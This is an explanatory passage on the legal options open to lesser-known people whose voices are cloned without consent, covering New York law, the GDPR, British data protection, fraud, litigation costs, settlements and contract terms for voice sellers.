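Suppose a receptionist leaves a company, and the company then clones her voice for its telephone menu without asking her. She has a fairly good case in several places, even though nobody outside the company knows her name. New York's Civil Rights Law covers any living person, so she would mainly have to show that the voice is recognisably hers and that the company used it commercially in the state. In the European Union, she could complain to a data protection authority free of charge and ask the company to delete her recordings. British data protection law offers similar remedies. She would have much less chance under trademark law or the rule in *Midler v. Ford*, because both depend on how well the public knows the voice.

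The receptionist's position is weaker if a former colleague makes the clone at home and uses it to mock her. The colleague isn't selling anything, so New York's law probably doesn't apply, and the GDPR excludes purely private activity. If the colleague posts the clip publicly, data protection law may apply. Laws on harassment or defamation might also help, depending on what the clip contains. If the colleague uses the voice to trick the receptionist's mother out of money, the police can treat it as fraud, but the mother is the main legal victim, and the receptionist may receive nothing.

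Cost often matters more than the wording of the law. Suing over a single clone can cost more than the speaker stands to win, and a lawsuit is no use if nobody can identify who made the clone. A written demand to a business is a cheaper first step. It worked for Cadol, who had a famous character and considerable publicity on her side, and for the YouTuber Jeff Geerling, who had a large audience. An unknown speaker has less influence but can still ask the platform hosting the clip to remove it.

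Some lesser-known performers do get as far as a settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actor, Company Request Stay to Settle AI Voice-Over Suit* (2026) reports that a California voice actor and a Texas company that sells car-cleaning products were close to one in February. Like the company that cloned Geerling's voice, an advertiser has a reputation to protect, which may make it a better target for a lawsuit than the maker of the voice-cloning software.

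People who sell recordings of their voices can improve their legal position before any dispute. Lehrman and Sage had no famous character to rely on, but they had messages in which the buyers promised to limit how they used the recordings. Sellers can ask for the same promise in writing, state that the price does not include cloning or AI training, and keep the reply.
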